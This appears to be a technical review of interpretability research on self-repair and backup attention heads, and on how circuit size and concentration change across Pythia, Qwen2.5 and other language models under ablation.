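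### How self-repair hides a head's role

When a researcher ablates a head, later heads and MLP layers receive a different input, so their outputs change too. Self-repair occurs when these changes push the logits back towards their original values, which makes the drop in performance smaller than the head's original contribution.

Suppose a model favours "Mary" by 3 logits in an IOI sentence. Head A contributes all 3 by copying the name. Head B, in a later layer, can also copy the name but adds nothing while A's output is present. Ablating a head sets its output to zero.

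| Heads ablated | A adds | B adds | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either of two heads, A and B, can do the task alone, a search that ablates one head at a time finds neither necessary, even though ablating both destroys the behaviour. The smallest circuit that can do the task has one head, which can be either A or B.

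The completeness criterion that Wang and colleagues introduced detects the missing head. Let F be the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K any set of heads in the circuit. The incompleteness score is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

and it should be small for every choice of K. If the circuit contains only A, removing A leaves the circuit with a logit difference of 0 and the model with 3, so the score is 3. If the circuit contains both heads, the score is 0 for every K.

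The whole model is always complete, so Wang and colleagues need a second criterion, minimality, to keep irrelevant heads out. For each head v in the circuit, there must be some set K whose removal makes v important:

|F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

Head B belongs in the circuit because, when K is head A, removing B as well lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0. A circuit can therefore be minimal in this sense and still have twice as many heads as the smallest one that does the task. All 26 heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit pass the test, although the weakest change the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

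### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by ablating the three name movers and taking the eight heads that then had the largest direct effect on the logits. Before the ablation, four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two mainly copied the subject.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much these heads contribute. Before any ablation, the eight heads together directly contributed 0.57 logits of the 2.57-logit margin between the two names. When the researchers ablated the name movers, this contribution rose to 1.68 and the margin fell only to 2.29. Fixing the backup heads at their original outputs, so that they could not respond, lowered the margin by another 0.57 logits. The backup heads therefore account for part of the repair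 but, unlike head B, they are not completely idle before the ablation.

Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so adding up single ablations would miss almost half of it.

### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

Self-repair also occurs in larger models and on other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how each later layer's direct effect changed.

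In the examples studied, when an attention layer promoting the model's top answer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more to that answer. This response was named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers normally lower the top answer's logit, but they lowered it less after the removal. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest.

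Self-repair doesn't require dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work without them. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, but this Chinchilla model repaired itself despite being trained without it. Dropout might still add redundancy in models trained with it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would have an effect similar to dropout's.

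This experiment treats each attention layer as one unit, so it can't show how many heads contribute. A restored share of 70% could come from one backup head or from dozens.

### Repair of individual heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on general text instead of a single task. Their models included GPT-2 small and medium, three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. They replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

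self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head was adding 0.5 logits and its ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They averaged this over the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect, because most heads do little on most tokens.

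The model partly compensated for the ablation of many heads in later layers, but this repair was incomplete on average and varied widely. Ablating the same head could worsen the prediction by almost the head's full direct effect on one token and improve the prediction on another. Rushing and Nanda therefore reject simple rules such as "late heads are 70% repaired".

Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length before the model computes the logits. Ablating a head often shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains grows. For a head with no later parts to respond to its loss, the change is

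Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where S and S′ are the factors before and after ablation, and "logit" is the original value. The first term is the repair. If S/S′ is 1.02 and the right token leads another by 10 logits, normalisation widens the lead by 0.2.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They sometimes describe this figure as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. The estimate is rough because they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme cases from dominating.

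Later MLP layers compensate for an ablated head through a small number of neurons that normally counteract it. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In one test on Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons involved differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160m, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

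Self-repair through normalisation adds no nodes to a circuit, because circuit studies don't treat normalisation as a node. Neurons that stop counteracting a head when it is ablated belong to MLP layers, which many circuits already include whole. These neurons would add nodes only to a circuit of individual neurons, and which ones were added would depend on the prompt. So a head can have a lot of self-repair without any backup heads.

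### Does self-repair increase with model size?

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several sizes but did not measure how it changes with size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared model sizes directly in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, a paper on why compression harms large models. They studied IOI in six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

Ablating the same number of heads would have been unfair, because ten heads contribute between 1.3 and 3.7 logits depending on the model. Gupta and colleagues therefore ablated the heads that contribute most to the right name until each model had lost a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. They split the outcome into parts that add up exactly:

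H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution removed, and H is the resulting fall in the logit difference. R is the repair from copy suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the predicted name but lower it less after the ablation. B is the response of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of normalisation.

In Pythia-410m, for example, D is 0.80, and the three kinds of repair supply 0.58, 0.16 and 0.12. They total 0.86, which is more than the loss, so the logit difference rises slightly. The last three columns of the table come from the published values and each model's number of heads. Gupta and colleagues excluded the ablated and copy suppression heads, then counted as backups the smallest set of heads that supplied 90% of the remaining heads' positive response.

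| Model | Contribution removed (D) | Fall in logit difference (H) | Backup heads | Share of D restored | Heads in model | Backups as share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 0.80 | −0.07 | 9 | 108% | 384 | 2.3% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.80 | −0.23 | 1 | 128% | 128 | 0.8% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.76 | −0.03 | 14 | 104% | 384 | 3.6% |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.48 | 19 | 46% | 1,024 | 1.9% |
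| Pythia-6.9b | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32 | 32% | 1,024 | 3.1% |
| Pythia-12b | 0.85 | 0.58 | 34 | 32% | 1,440 | 2.4% |

The three smaller models restore everything they lose, while the two largest restore about a third of what they lose. The number of backup heads grows almost fourfold from Pythia-410m to Pythia-12b, about as fast as the total number of heads. A complete circuit for the larger model would therefore probably include more backups, although they protect its performance less well.

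Some of the difference in repair comes from copy suppression. Gupta and colleagues tracked two suppression heads in each model. These heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410m but only 0.2 in Pythia-12b, so the larger model has less suppression to lose.

The backup heads also restore less in total, though they still matter. In Pythia-12b, the surviving heads outside the suppression pair have a net response of only 0.07 logits, but fixing the 34 backups at their original outputs causes a loss of 0.30 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that when many heads respond, some of their changes may cancel out, but they have not tested this.

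Repair can itself have a backup, as in Pythia-1b. The model's one backup head accounts for most of a 1.1-logit response, yet holding that head fixed causes a loss of only 0.10 logits. Holding it and the two suppression heads fixed together causes a loss of 1.04. The suppression heads barely respond when the backup head can respond, so they probably take over when it can't. Testing the backup head alone would make it look almost irrelevant, just as single ablations do for heads A and B.

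A looser count of redundant heads also grows with model size. Gupta and colleagues counted the heads that, on enough prompts, attend most strongly either to the right name or from the second mention of the subject to the first. They found 98 in Pythia-410m and 389 in Pythia-12b. Such heads make up between 21% and 28% of all heads in each of the six models, so a circuit that included every head able to take part would grow roughly in proportion to the total number of heads.

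Pythia's shared training data makes this a better comparison than most, but it doesn't isolate size, because the number of heads usually changes along with the number of parameters. Two pairs avoid this problem. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have the same number of layers and heads, as do Pythia-2.8b and Pythia-6.9b. In both pairs, the larger model has more backup heads (1.6 and 1.7 times as many). However, there is only one trained model at each size, and retraining with a different random seed might change the counts by as much. The published error ranges cover only variation between prompts.

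Meta's OPT language models provide a partial check. When Gupta and colleagues damaged the name-copying heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits, 41% of the loss in their contribution reached the output in the 125-million-parameter model and 98% in the 6.7-billion-parameter model. In Pythia, the same test gave 55% at 410 million parameters and 91% at 12 billion. These results support the finding that larger models repair less, but not the finding that they have more backup heads, because the test did not count backup heads.

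Weaker self-repair could also make the circuits that discovery methods report larger. If later components in a larger model make up for less of the damage from removing an edge, more edges will exceed ACDC's threshold and stay in the circuit. Some of the growth in the Pythia copying circuits could therefore come from a decline in self-repair, though nobody has tested this on that task.

### Redundancy can change without a change in size

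Comparing unrelated models can produce a misleading trend. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images, in cases where the image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed some answers, and 85.5% of those answers could not be changed by ablating any single head. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. The larger model has more redundancy, but the two models also differ in design and training, and the paper attributes the difference in redundancy to architecture.

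Redundancy can change as a single small model trains. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed two heads in Pythia-14m that help disambiguate words. After 2,000 training steps, ablating both heads did much more damage than ablating either one. By the end of training, ablating the second head alone did nearly as much damage as ablating both. The first head had become almost unnecessary, so a circuit could lose a node without any change in model size.

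If Rushing and Nanda's preferred explanation for backup heads is right, deeper models should have more of them, because they have more layers in which such heads could form. They suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to detect the need does it and signals that it is done. Later heads act only if the signal is missing. In support, they note that GPT-2 small's backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text without any ablation. The backups also start copying if they receive the residual stream as it was when the name movers read it. But previous token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way, so extra depth might add backups to only some parts of a circuit.

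### Which redundant heads does a search find?

Researchers can patch in two directions. Removing information from one part of the model during a clean run tests whether that part is necessary, while restoring the part's clean output during a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient.

Removing heads and restoring them can identify different parts of a circuit. When two heads are active but the model needs only one, removing just one changes nothing, so the removal test finds neither. Restoring either one brings back the right answer, so the restoration test finds both. If the model needs both heads, removal finds both and restoring a single head finds neither. Gong and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues combined removal and restoration to recover redundant paths that standard searches leave out.

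Neither direction detects a completely dormant backup such as head B. Removing B from the clean run has no effect, and neither does restoring its clean output, because that output is zero. Gong and colleagues prove that such measurements on the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

To solve this, they ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known heads, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. Head B's effect would grow from 0 to 3 logits once head A was removed. They compared rankings by the probability that a documented backup head in GPT-2 small ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance.

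| Ranking method | Probability that a backup ranks higher |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.58 |
| Ablating each head alone | 0.60 |
| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.94 |

EAP-IG, which Tigges and colleagues used to count nodes across the Pythia family, ranks the backups only slightly better than chance. Their counts therefore probably include few backups that are nearly idle in the intact model, and the growth they found with model size may come mostly from heads that are already active. ACDC can also miss backups, since it may keep only one of two redundant routes.

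Adding the eight top-ranked heads from Gong and colleagues' method to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. Their test covers only one choice of K, the three name movers, so it is much easier than testing every possible set. A low score also doesn't prove that the added heads are backups. Choosing the heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed reduced incompleteness further, to 0.18, but ablating those heads did not reproduce the effect of ablating the documented backups as closely.

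The evidence beyond the name movers is weaker. Across 12 tests involving four kinds of head, the average correlation between a head's growth in effect and the repair it provided was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method chose completed circuits for repeated text better than random heads did, but they beat the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight.

Rushing and Nanda see self-repair as a limited problem for finding circuits, since the goal is only to decide whether each part is important. A crucial head usually remains noticeable after partial repair, but borderline heads may be wrongly included or left out. These errors matter more when comparing circuit sizes, which depend on how many borderline heads are included.

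### Are backups spare parts or a side effect of ablation?

Ablation can put a model into an internal state that no real input would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of this, as the repair from normalisation appears to be. In that case, self-repair after ablation wouldn't show that the model contains a backup component.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further, arguing that apparent backups were already responding to the ablated part before it was removed. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They varied the strength λ of this signal, rather than just deleting it, from 1 (intact) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then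 measured the contribution E of each later component r, such as a neuron, to the right answer.

A spare that switches on should contribute the same amount until the signal becomes weak enough, then suddenly contribute more. Ahmad and colleagues instead found roughly straight lines:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

Here own_r is what the component contributes when λ is 0, and γ_r is how strongly it depends on the signal. If γ_r is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens, which looks like self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two strengths in between, explaining 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. They acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well.

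On IOI in GPT-2 small, they could test ten heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. Seven followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of an influence already at work in the intact model.

Gong and colleagues' experiments are evidence against the claim that backups are merely a product of disruption. When they kept normalisation fixed, the documented backups' effect still grew about 80% as much, and these heads stood out more clearly from the others. They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they removed the 16 best-matching sets, the backups ranked no better than chance, so the response is specific to losing the name movers.

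This doesn't refute Ahmad and colleagues, because a fixed connection to the name movers would be equally specific. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups respond more strongly as more name movers are removed, which fits a gradual effect better than a single switch. Both accounts can be partly right, since a head may have a fixed connection to the name movers and still take over their function when they are removed.

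The Pythia results suggest the source of the repair varies between models. In Pythia-410m, about two thirds of the repair comes from suppression heads that are already active before the ablation. In Pythia-1.4b, nearly all of it comes from other heads that start to contribute more. When Gupta and colleagues cut only the direct connections from the ablated heads to the backups, the backups barely responded, so they seem to react to wider changes in the computation.

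Whether a head adds to circuit size depends on whether it affects the model's output before the ablation. A suppression head that affects the intact model's output can belong in an ordinary faithful circuit, and counting it again as a backup would exaggerate the redundancy. A head that contributes only after other heads are ablated adds to the count only when researchers require completeness. To compare redundancy across model sizes, researchers would need to count these two groups separately and weaken the name movers by the same amount in each model.

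## Does a task concentrate in fewer heads or spread over more as models grow?

Larger models have more heads and neurons, and researchers have two opposite expectations of how this affects circuits. Each function might have its own heads and neurons, which would make circuits cleaner and easier to find. Or each function might spread over so many of them that no single one matters much.

In the most direct comparison, the answer depends on the model family. Breaking a task in Pythia takes more ablations at 6.9 billion parameters than at 1.4 billion, but the count grows more slowly than the number of heads. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models break after very few ablations at every size, probably because of a bottleneck that many tasks depend on rather than a small circuit.

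These counts measure concentration, not circuit size. If a task depends on a single head, ablating that head causes 100% damage. If ten heads contribute equally and nothing compensates for their loss, it takes eight ablations to cause 80% damage.

### How many ablations it takes to break a task

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. Venkatesh scored each model's heads one by one, then ablated them from the highest score down until the model had lost 80% of its performance.

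- **IOI** used 500 sentences per model and the logit difference between the two names.
- **Induction** used 200 sequences of random tokens. A pair of tokens, A and B, appears once, and A returns at the end, so the model should predict B.
- **Factual recall** used 493 statements with a one-token ending, such as "The capital of France is", and measured accuracy.

Venkatesh ran the factual recall task twice, once with all the facts each model knows and once with only the facts that all three models in its family know. The second version keeps the difficulty the same across model sizes.

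| Model | Heads | IOI | Induction | Facts known to the whole family | Facts known to each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that a model's type of attention predicts how concentrated its circuits are better than its size does.

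### The trend within Pythia

The tasks depend on more heads in Pythia-6.9b than in Pythia-1.4b, but on a smaller share of them. The number of heads a task depends on rises 1.5-fold for IOI, 1.3-fold for induction and 1.9-fold for the shared facts, while the total number of heads in the model rises 2.7-fold. On induction, the share falls from 5.7% to 2.7%.

The smallest model, Pythia-160m, doesn't fit this trend, but its results are hard to interpret. It does far worse than random guessing on the induction sequences, so it has no measurable behaviour to disrupt. Yet Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the same model copies words correctly more than 90% of the time on their task, so the failure may come from the random-token prompts.

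The IOI counts are fragile because the average logit gap between the right name and the other name is only 0.29 to 0.55 in the Pythia models. A gap of 0.29 makes the right name about 1.3 times as likely as the other. GPT-2 small had a gap of 3.56 on the sentences used to find its circuit. In Pythia-160m, 80% damage is therefore a loss of 0.23 logits. Venkatesh also ranked the heads using only 20 sentences, so the differences between two, three and five ablations could easily be noise.

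On factual recall, the trend depends on which facts are tested. When each model is tested on the facts it knows, the head count falls from 135 to 36 to 4 as models grow, so the largest model looks by far the most concentrated. On the facts shared across models, the count goes from 135 to 50 to 93.

The mix of facts could explain the difference. Pythia-6.9b recalls 357 facts, including 84 that all three Pythia models recall. If it loses 80% of its accuracy on the 357, it gets about 286 wrong, but it could still answer most of the 84 easier ones correctly. Removing four heads may be enough to disrupt recall of the harder facts, while the model can still recall the easier ones after losing dozens. Larger models recall more hard facts, so a trend towards concentration could appear even if the recall of any given fact stayed equally spread out.

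The count of 135 is also strange because Pythia-160m has only 144 heads, which means the model keeps more than a fifth of its accuracy until 94% of its heads are ablated. Its answers to these easy questions may depend little on attention. The order of ablation may also be poor, since a head with a backup looks unimportant when tested alone, and a greedy search can leave it until late.

Research on word meanings gives some support to the idea that a task spreads over more heads as models grow. *Start Making Sense(s)* ablated heads in Pythia-410m that help distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. Performance fell slightly on average across layers but not at the best-performing layer, which suggests that the functions of individual heads overlap.

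### The count depends on how heads are chosen, and on whether heads are the unit

For induction, a different selection rule gives much smaller numbers. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, selected heads by how strongly they attend to the token that followed the earlier copy. Ablating these heads did more damage than ablating the same number of other heads from the same layers. Xu reports that a circuit of 3 to 6 heads was necessary for induction in every model tested, which ranged from 51 million parameters to about a billion active parameters. Circuits for all the capabilities studied had 3 to 11 heads, and Xu concludes that circuits grow more slowly than the total number of heads.

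The number of heads found depends on the cut-off as much here as it does in edge-based searches. In Pythia-1b, three heads attend to the right position at least 50 times as strongly as evenly spread attention would, and they account for 94% of the effect on accuracy. Lowering the cut-off to 30 gives six heads, and lowering it to 10 gives 11. The circuit also explains a behaviour that the model rarely shows, since it predicts the right token only 4% of the time before any ablation.

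A task can also be spread over heads but concentrated in some other unit. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how well the directions that one part writes to the residual stream line up with the directions that a later part reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

W is the matrix with which the first part writes, R is the matrix with which the second part reads, and ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a matrix. The score runs from 0, when the second part can't read anything the first part writes, to 1. Wang pooled these scores over all heads to identify two dimensions of the residual stream in each of six models, which had 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Deleting the two dimensions destroyed 82–96% of each model's ability to do induction.

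Pythia-6.9b takes 28 head ablations to break in Venkatesh's test, but it also breaks after losing two of its residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. Many heads take part in induction, and they seem to depend on the same two dimensions. Like Venkatesh's counts, this result identifies something the model needs for the task, but the two dimensions are not a circuit that could do it alone.

### How grouped-query attention affects the count

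Pythia uses standard multi-head attention, in which every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head or KV head. If r query heads share each KV head, query head i computes

softmax( Q_i · K_gᵀ / √d ) · V_g, with g = ⌊i/r⌋

Here Q_i contains the head's own queries, K_g and V_g contain the keys and values it shares with its group, and d is the length of each query and key. The softmax turns the matches between queries and keys into attention weights. Developers use GQA to save memory. A model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and sharing them reduces the memory this takes by a factor of r.

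Venkatesh argues that GQA also concentrates circuits. Each KV head supplies the information that a group of query heads moves between tokens, so ablating it disrupts all of them. In multi-head attention, query heads don't share a KV head.

But this also means that one ablation in Qwen2.5 removes more of the model than one in Pythia, because each KV head serves six query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh's top five IOI heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of the first layer. All five share one KV head, so the list probably counts the same ablation five times.

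The next table converts the counts into query heads. The induction figures are upper limits, calculated as if each ablation removed a different KV head.

| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts known to the whole family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | up to 14 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | up to 36 | 6 |
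| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | up to 42 | 7 |

In this unit, Qwen2.5 no longer looks more concentrated on IOI, and it might not be more concentrated on induction in the two larger models. The difference on factual recall remains large. Researchers could separate the effect of sharing from that of counting by ablating single query heads in Qwen2.5, or groups of six or seven heads at a time in Pythia.

GQA is also only one of many differences between Pythia and Qwen2.5, which have different training data, tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) and training recipes. Venkatesh also presented facts to the Pythia models as sentences to complete and to the Qwen2.5 models as questions to answer. Venkatesh acknowledges that the study can't fully separate the effects of architecture from those of training, and that this would require matched models trained with and without GQA. Comparing Qwen2.5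 models of different sizes doesn't isolate the effect of GQA either, because the number of query heads per KV head barely changes between them.

Venkatesh also claims that GQA makes circuits more stable. In Qwen2.5, the most important heads are the same for both sets of facts, while in the two larger Pythia models they change. However, the two sets overlap much more in Qwen2.5, where the shared facts make up 70–86% of what each model knows, compared with 32% for Pythia-1.4b and 24% for Pythia-6.9b. In Pythia-160m, where they make up 92%, the count doesn't change between the sets either. The apparent stability may therefore come from testing Qwen2.5 twice on mostly the same facts.

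### Why one head in the first layer can break a task

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the KV head whose ablation breaks IOI is in layer 0, the first layer. The same head is the most important one for factual recall, and ablating it in Qwen2.5-1.5B lowers accuracy on that task by 97%. Picking a name out of a sentence has little in common with recalling the capital of France, so the model may need this head for almost everything, since every later layer uses the first layer's output.

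A model can fail at a task after one ablation even when the task needs a large circuit. For example, GPT-2 small fails at IOI when researchers ablate its first MLP layer.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, developed a way to separate parts that carry the content of an answer from parts that only keep the computation working. They replace one part's output with its output on another prompt, or with zero, and compare the damage:

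δ = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 · Var Y) − E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / (2 · Var Y)

Y is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Y_swap and Y_zero are the values of Y after each change, E is the average over prompts, and Var is the variance. If δ is positive, wrong content does more harm than no content, so the part carries information specific to the prompt. If δ is negative, the model mainly needs the part to be there.

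On factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B, δ is strongly negative for the layer 0 attention heads as a group and positive for attention in layers 21 to 23. GPT-2 small shows a similar pattern on IOI, where δ is −0.12 for the first MLP layer and +0.45 for attention in layer 9. These results support the view that layer 0 in Qwen2.5 plays a general supporting role and that later heads carry the content specific to the question.

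The label is only approximate, because swapping layer 0's output also does more damage than swapping the output of any other attention or MLP layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Guo and colleagues changed outputs only at the last token of the prompt, so they did not test what layer 0 does at earlier tokens.

A search for the IOI circuit in the instruction-tuned version of the same model also points to later layers. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) used five pairs of prompts that swap which of two people gave an item to the other. The search covered 364 parts, made up of 336 query heads and 28 MLP layers. Khemais patched outputs from one prompt into the other, adding parts until there were six. Patching six parts moved the model at least 96% of the way to the other answer in four of the five pairs, and 67% of the way in the fifth.

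Head 9 in layer 25 appeared in all five circuits, and head 6 in layer 19 appeared in four. The other 16 parts appeared in at most three circuits each, and most appeared in only one. No head in the first layer recurred the way the bottleneck in Venkatesh's results would suggest. A likely reason is that patching preserves anything a part does the same way for both prompts, while ablation removes it.

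Khemais also found that the parts that can switch the answer are not always the parts the model depends on. When Khemais set the six parts of each circuit to zero, the gap between the two prompts shrank to 17–40% of its original size in four pairs but only to 76% in the fifth, even though those six parts had been enough to switch the answer completely. Five prompt pairs are too few to establish how often this happens, but this case is why researchers can't infer the size of a sufficient circuit from the number of ablations needed to break a task.

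A part can be vital to a task without doing anything specific to it, for example by setting the scale of the model's activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks a model's weight matrices into small subcomponents, removing one bias-like subcomponent of an attention layer almost completely destroyed performance on a prediction. Removing all the others in that layer's part of the circuit lowered the probability of the right token only from 0.547 to 0.498. Many later parts probably depend on the bias-like subcomponent to keep their inputs at the usual size. Nobody has established that the KV head in Qwen2.5 works this way, but if it did, removing it would cause the same pattern of damage.

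Attention in early layers also matters for a wide range of tasks in *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024), which found that access to earlier tokens is far more important in a model's bottom layers than in its top ones. In some cases, models still performed surprisingly well when the top layers skipped attention, but their accuracy on arithmetic exercises fell to chance.

Even a head that passes several tests may not have the role a researcher assigns to it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examined heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two other models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to see whether any of them holds the model's choice of which computation to perform. Such a head should be necessary for the behaviour, contain readable information about the choice, repair the behaviour when researchers restore the head's output, and transfer the choice to another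 prompt. No tested head met all four conditions. Venkatesh's ablations test only whether a head is necessary.

Venkatesh did ablate randomly chosen middle-layer heads as a control, and this caused no damage. So it isn't true that any ablation breaks the model, but the layer-0 KV head could still be essential for everything the model does. The induction results don't settle this either, because for that task Venkatesh measured how strongly heads attend to the right position. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the high-scoring heads cluster around layers 14 to 20. A better control would ablate the layer-0 KV head while the model predicts ordinary text or does an unrelated task. If performance collapsed there too, we would learn almost nothing about the IOI circuit from the single ablation.

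### Does Qwen2.5 change abruptly with size?

Venkatesh also reports a "phase transition" in factual recall between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in which the circuit collapses to a single bottleneck, but the evidence is inconsistent. Venkatesh writes that Qwen2.5-0.5B requires eight ablations, but also that all three models require exactly one, and the results table lists one for each. The circuit became more concentrated if eight is correct, but the count did not change if the correct number is one.

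There is stronger evidence that the most important heads change location as models grow than that a task concentrates or spreads out. The most important head for factual recall is in layer 4 of Qwen2.5-0.5B and in layer 0 of the two larger models. Ablating all the heads in layer 0 reduces accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by 97% and 93% in the other two. For IOI, the most important head moves from layer 23, the last layer of the smallest model, to layer 0.

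The three models can't show whether this change is abrupt, because none has between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Each size is also represented by only one training run, and the smallest model has 24 layers while the others have 28.

### Do single features get their own neurons?

In the earlier paper *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied the same question for neurons in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations in one MLP layer to detect more than 100 features of the input, such as whether a text is Python code.

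Each probe could use at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works well, one neuron is enough to identify the feature. If the probe needs many neurons, the model spreads the feature over them. Gurnee and colleagues scored each probe on new examples with

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

where P is the share of the probe's detections that are right and R is the share of true cases it detects.

On average, larger models represented features more sparsely, meaning that fewer neurons were enough to represent each one. This fits the expectation that larger models give functions their own parts, but the pattern varied between features. Some gained a dedicated neuron as models grew. Others split into finer features. For example, a neuron for one language might be replaced by several for different kinds of text in that language. Many features stayed the same or changed with no clear pattern.

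How widely a feature is spread also depends on the layer. In early layers, models often represent a feature, such as the phrase "social security", through a combination of neurons that each respond to many unrelated things, which is called superposition. Middle layers have neurons that seem dedicated to broader features, such as the programming language of a text. A single average over features and layers therefore mixes features concentrated in a few neurons with features spread over many.

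Part of the average trend could arise because larger models have more neurons to choose from. Each MLP layer has 2,048 neurons in Pythia-70m and 16,384 in Pythia-6.9b, so the best single neuron may match a feature more closely in the larger model even if that model is no better organised. Gurnee and colleagues also used an early release of Pythia, which its developers have since updated.

A probe also finds neurons from which a feature can be read, whether or not the model uses them. A larger model could have a single neuron that clearly represents a feature and still do the related task through a different, scattered set of neurons on each prompt, as Li and Subramani's results would suggest.

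## Do larger models trained with few connections have smaller circuits?

In the small models tested so far, wider models have smaller circuits and predict text better when researchers hold most of the weights at zero and fix the number of nonzero weights. In the ordinary Pythia models, circuits mostly gain parts as the model grows. The sparse models show that a larger model can have smaller circuits, but they don't show that larger models usually do, because ordinary models train without this constraint.

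The main evidence comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on Python code and measured their circuits for 20 simple coding tasks.

### Training with most weights at zero

A channel is one of the numbers that make up the residual stream. In an ordinary transformer, an MLP neuron has one weight for each channel it reads from and one for each channel it writes to. With 2,048 channels, each neuron has 4,096 weights, nearly all of them nonzero.

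Gao and colleagues add a step to ordinary training to reduce the number of nonzero weights. After each update, they keep the same fraction of weights in every matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again later because the optimiser still computes an update for every weight.

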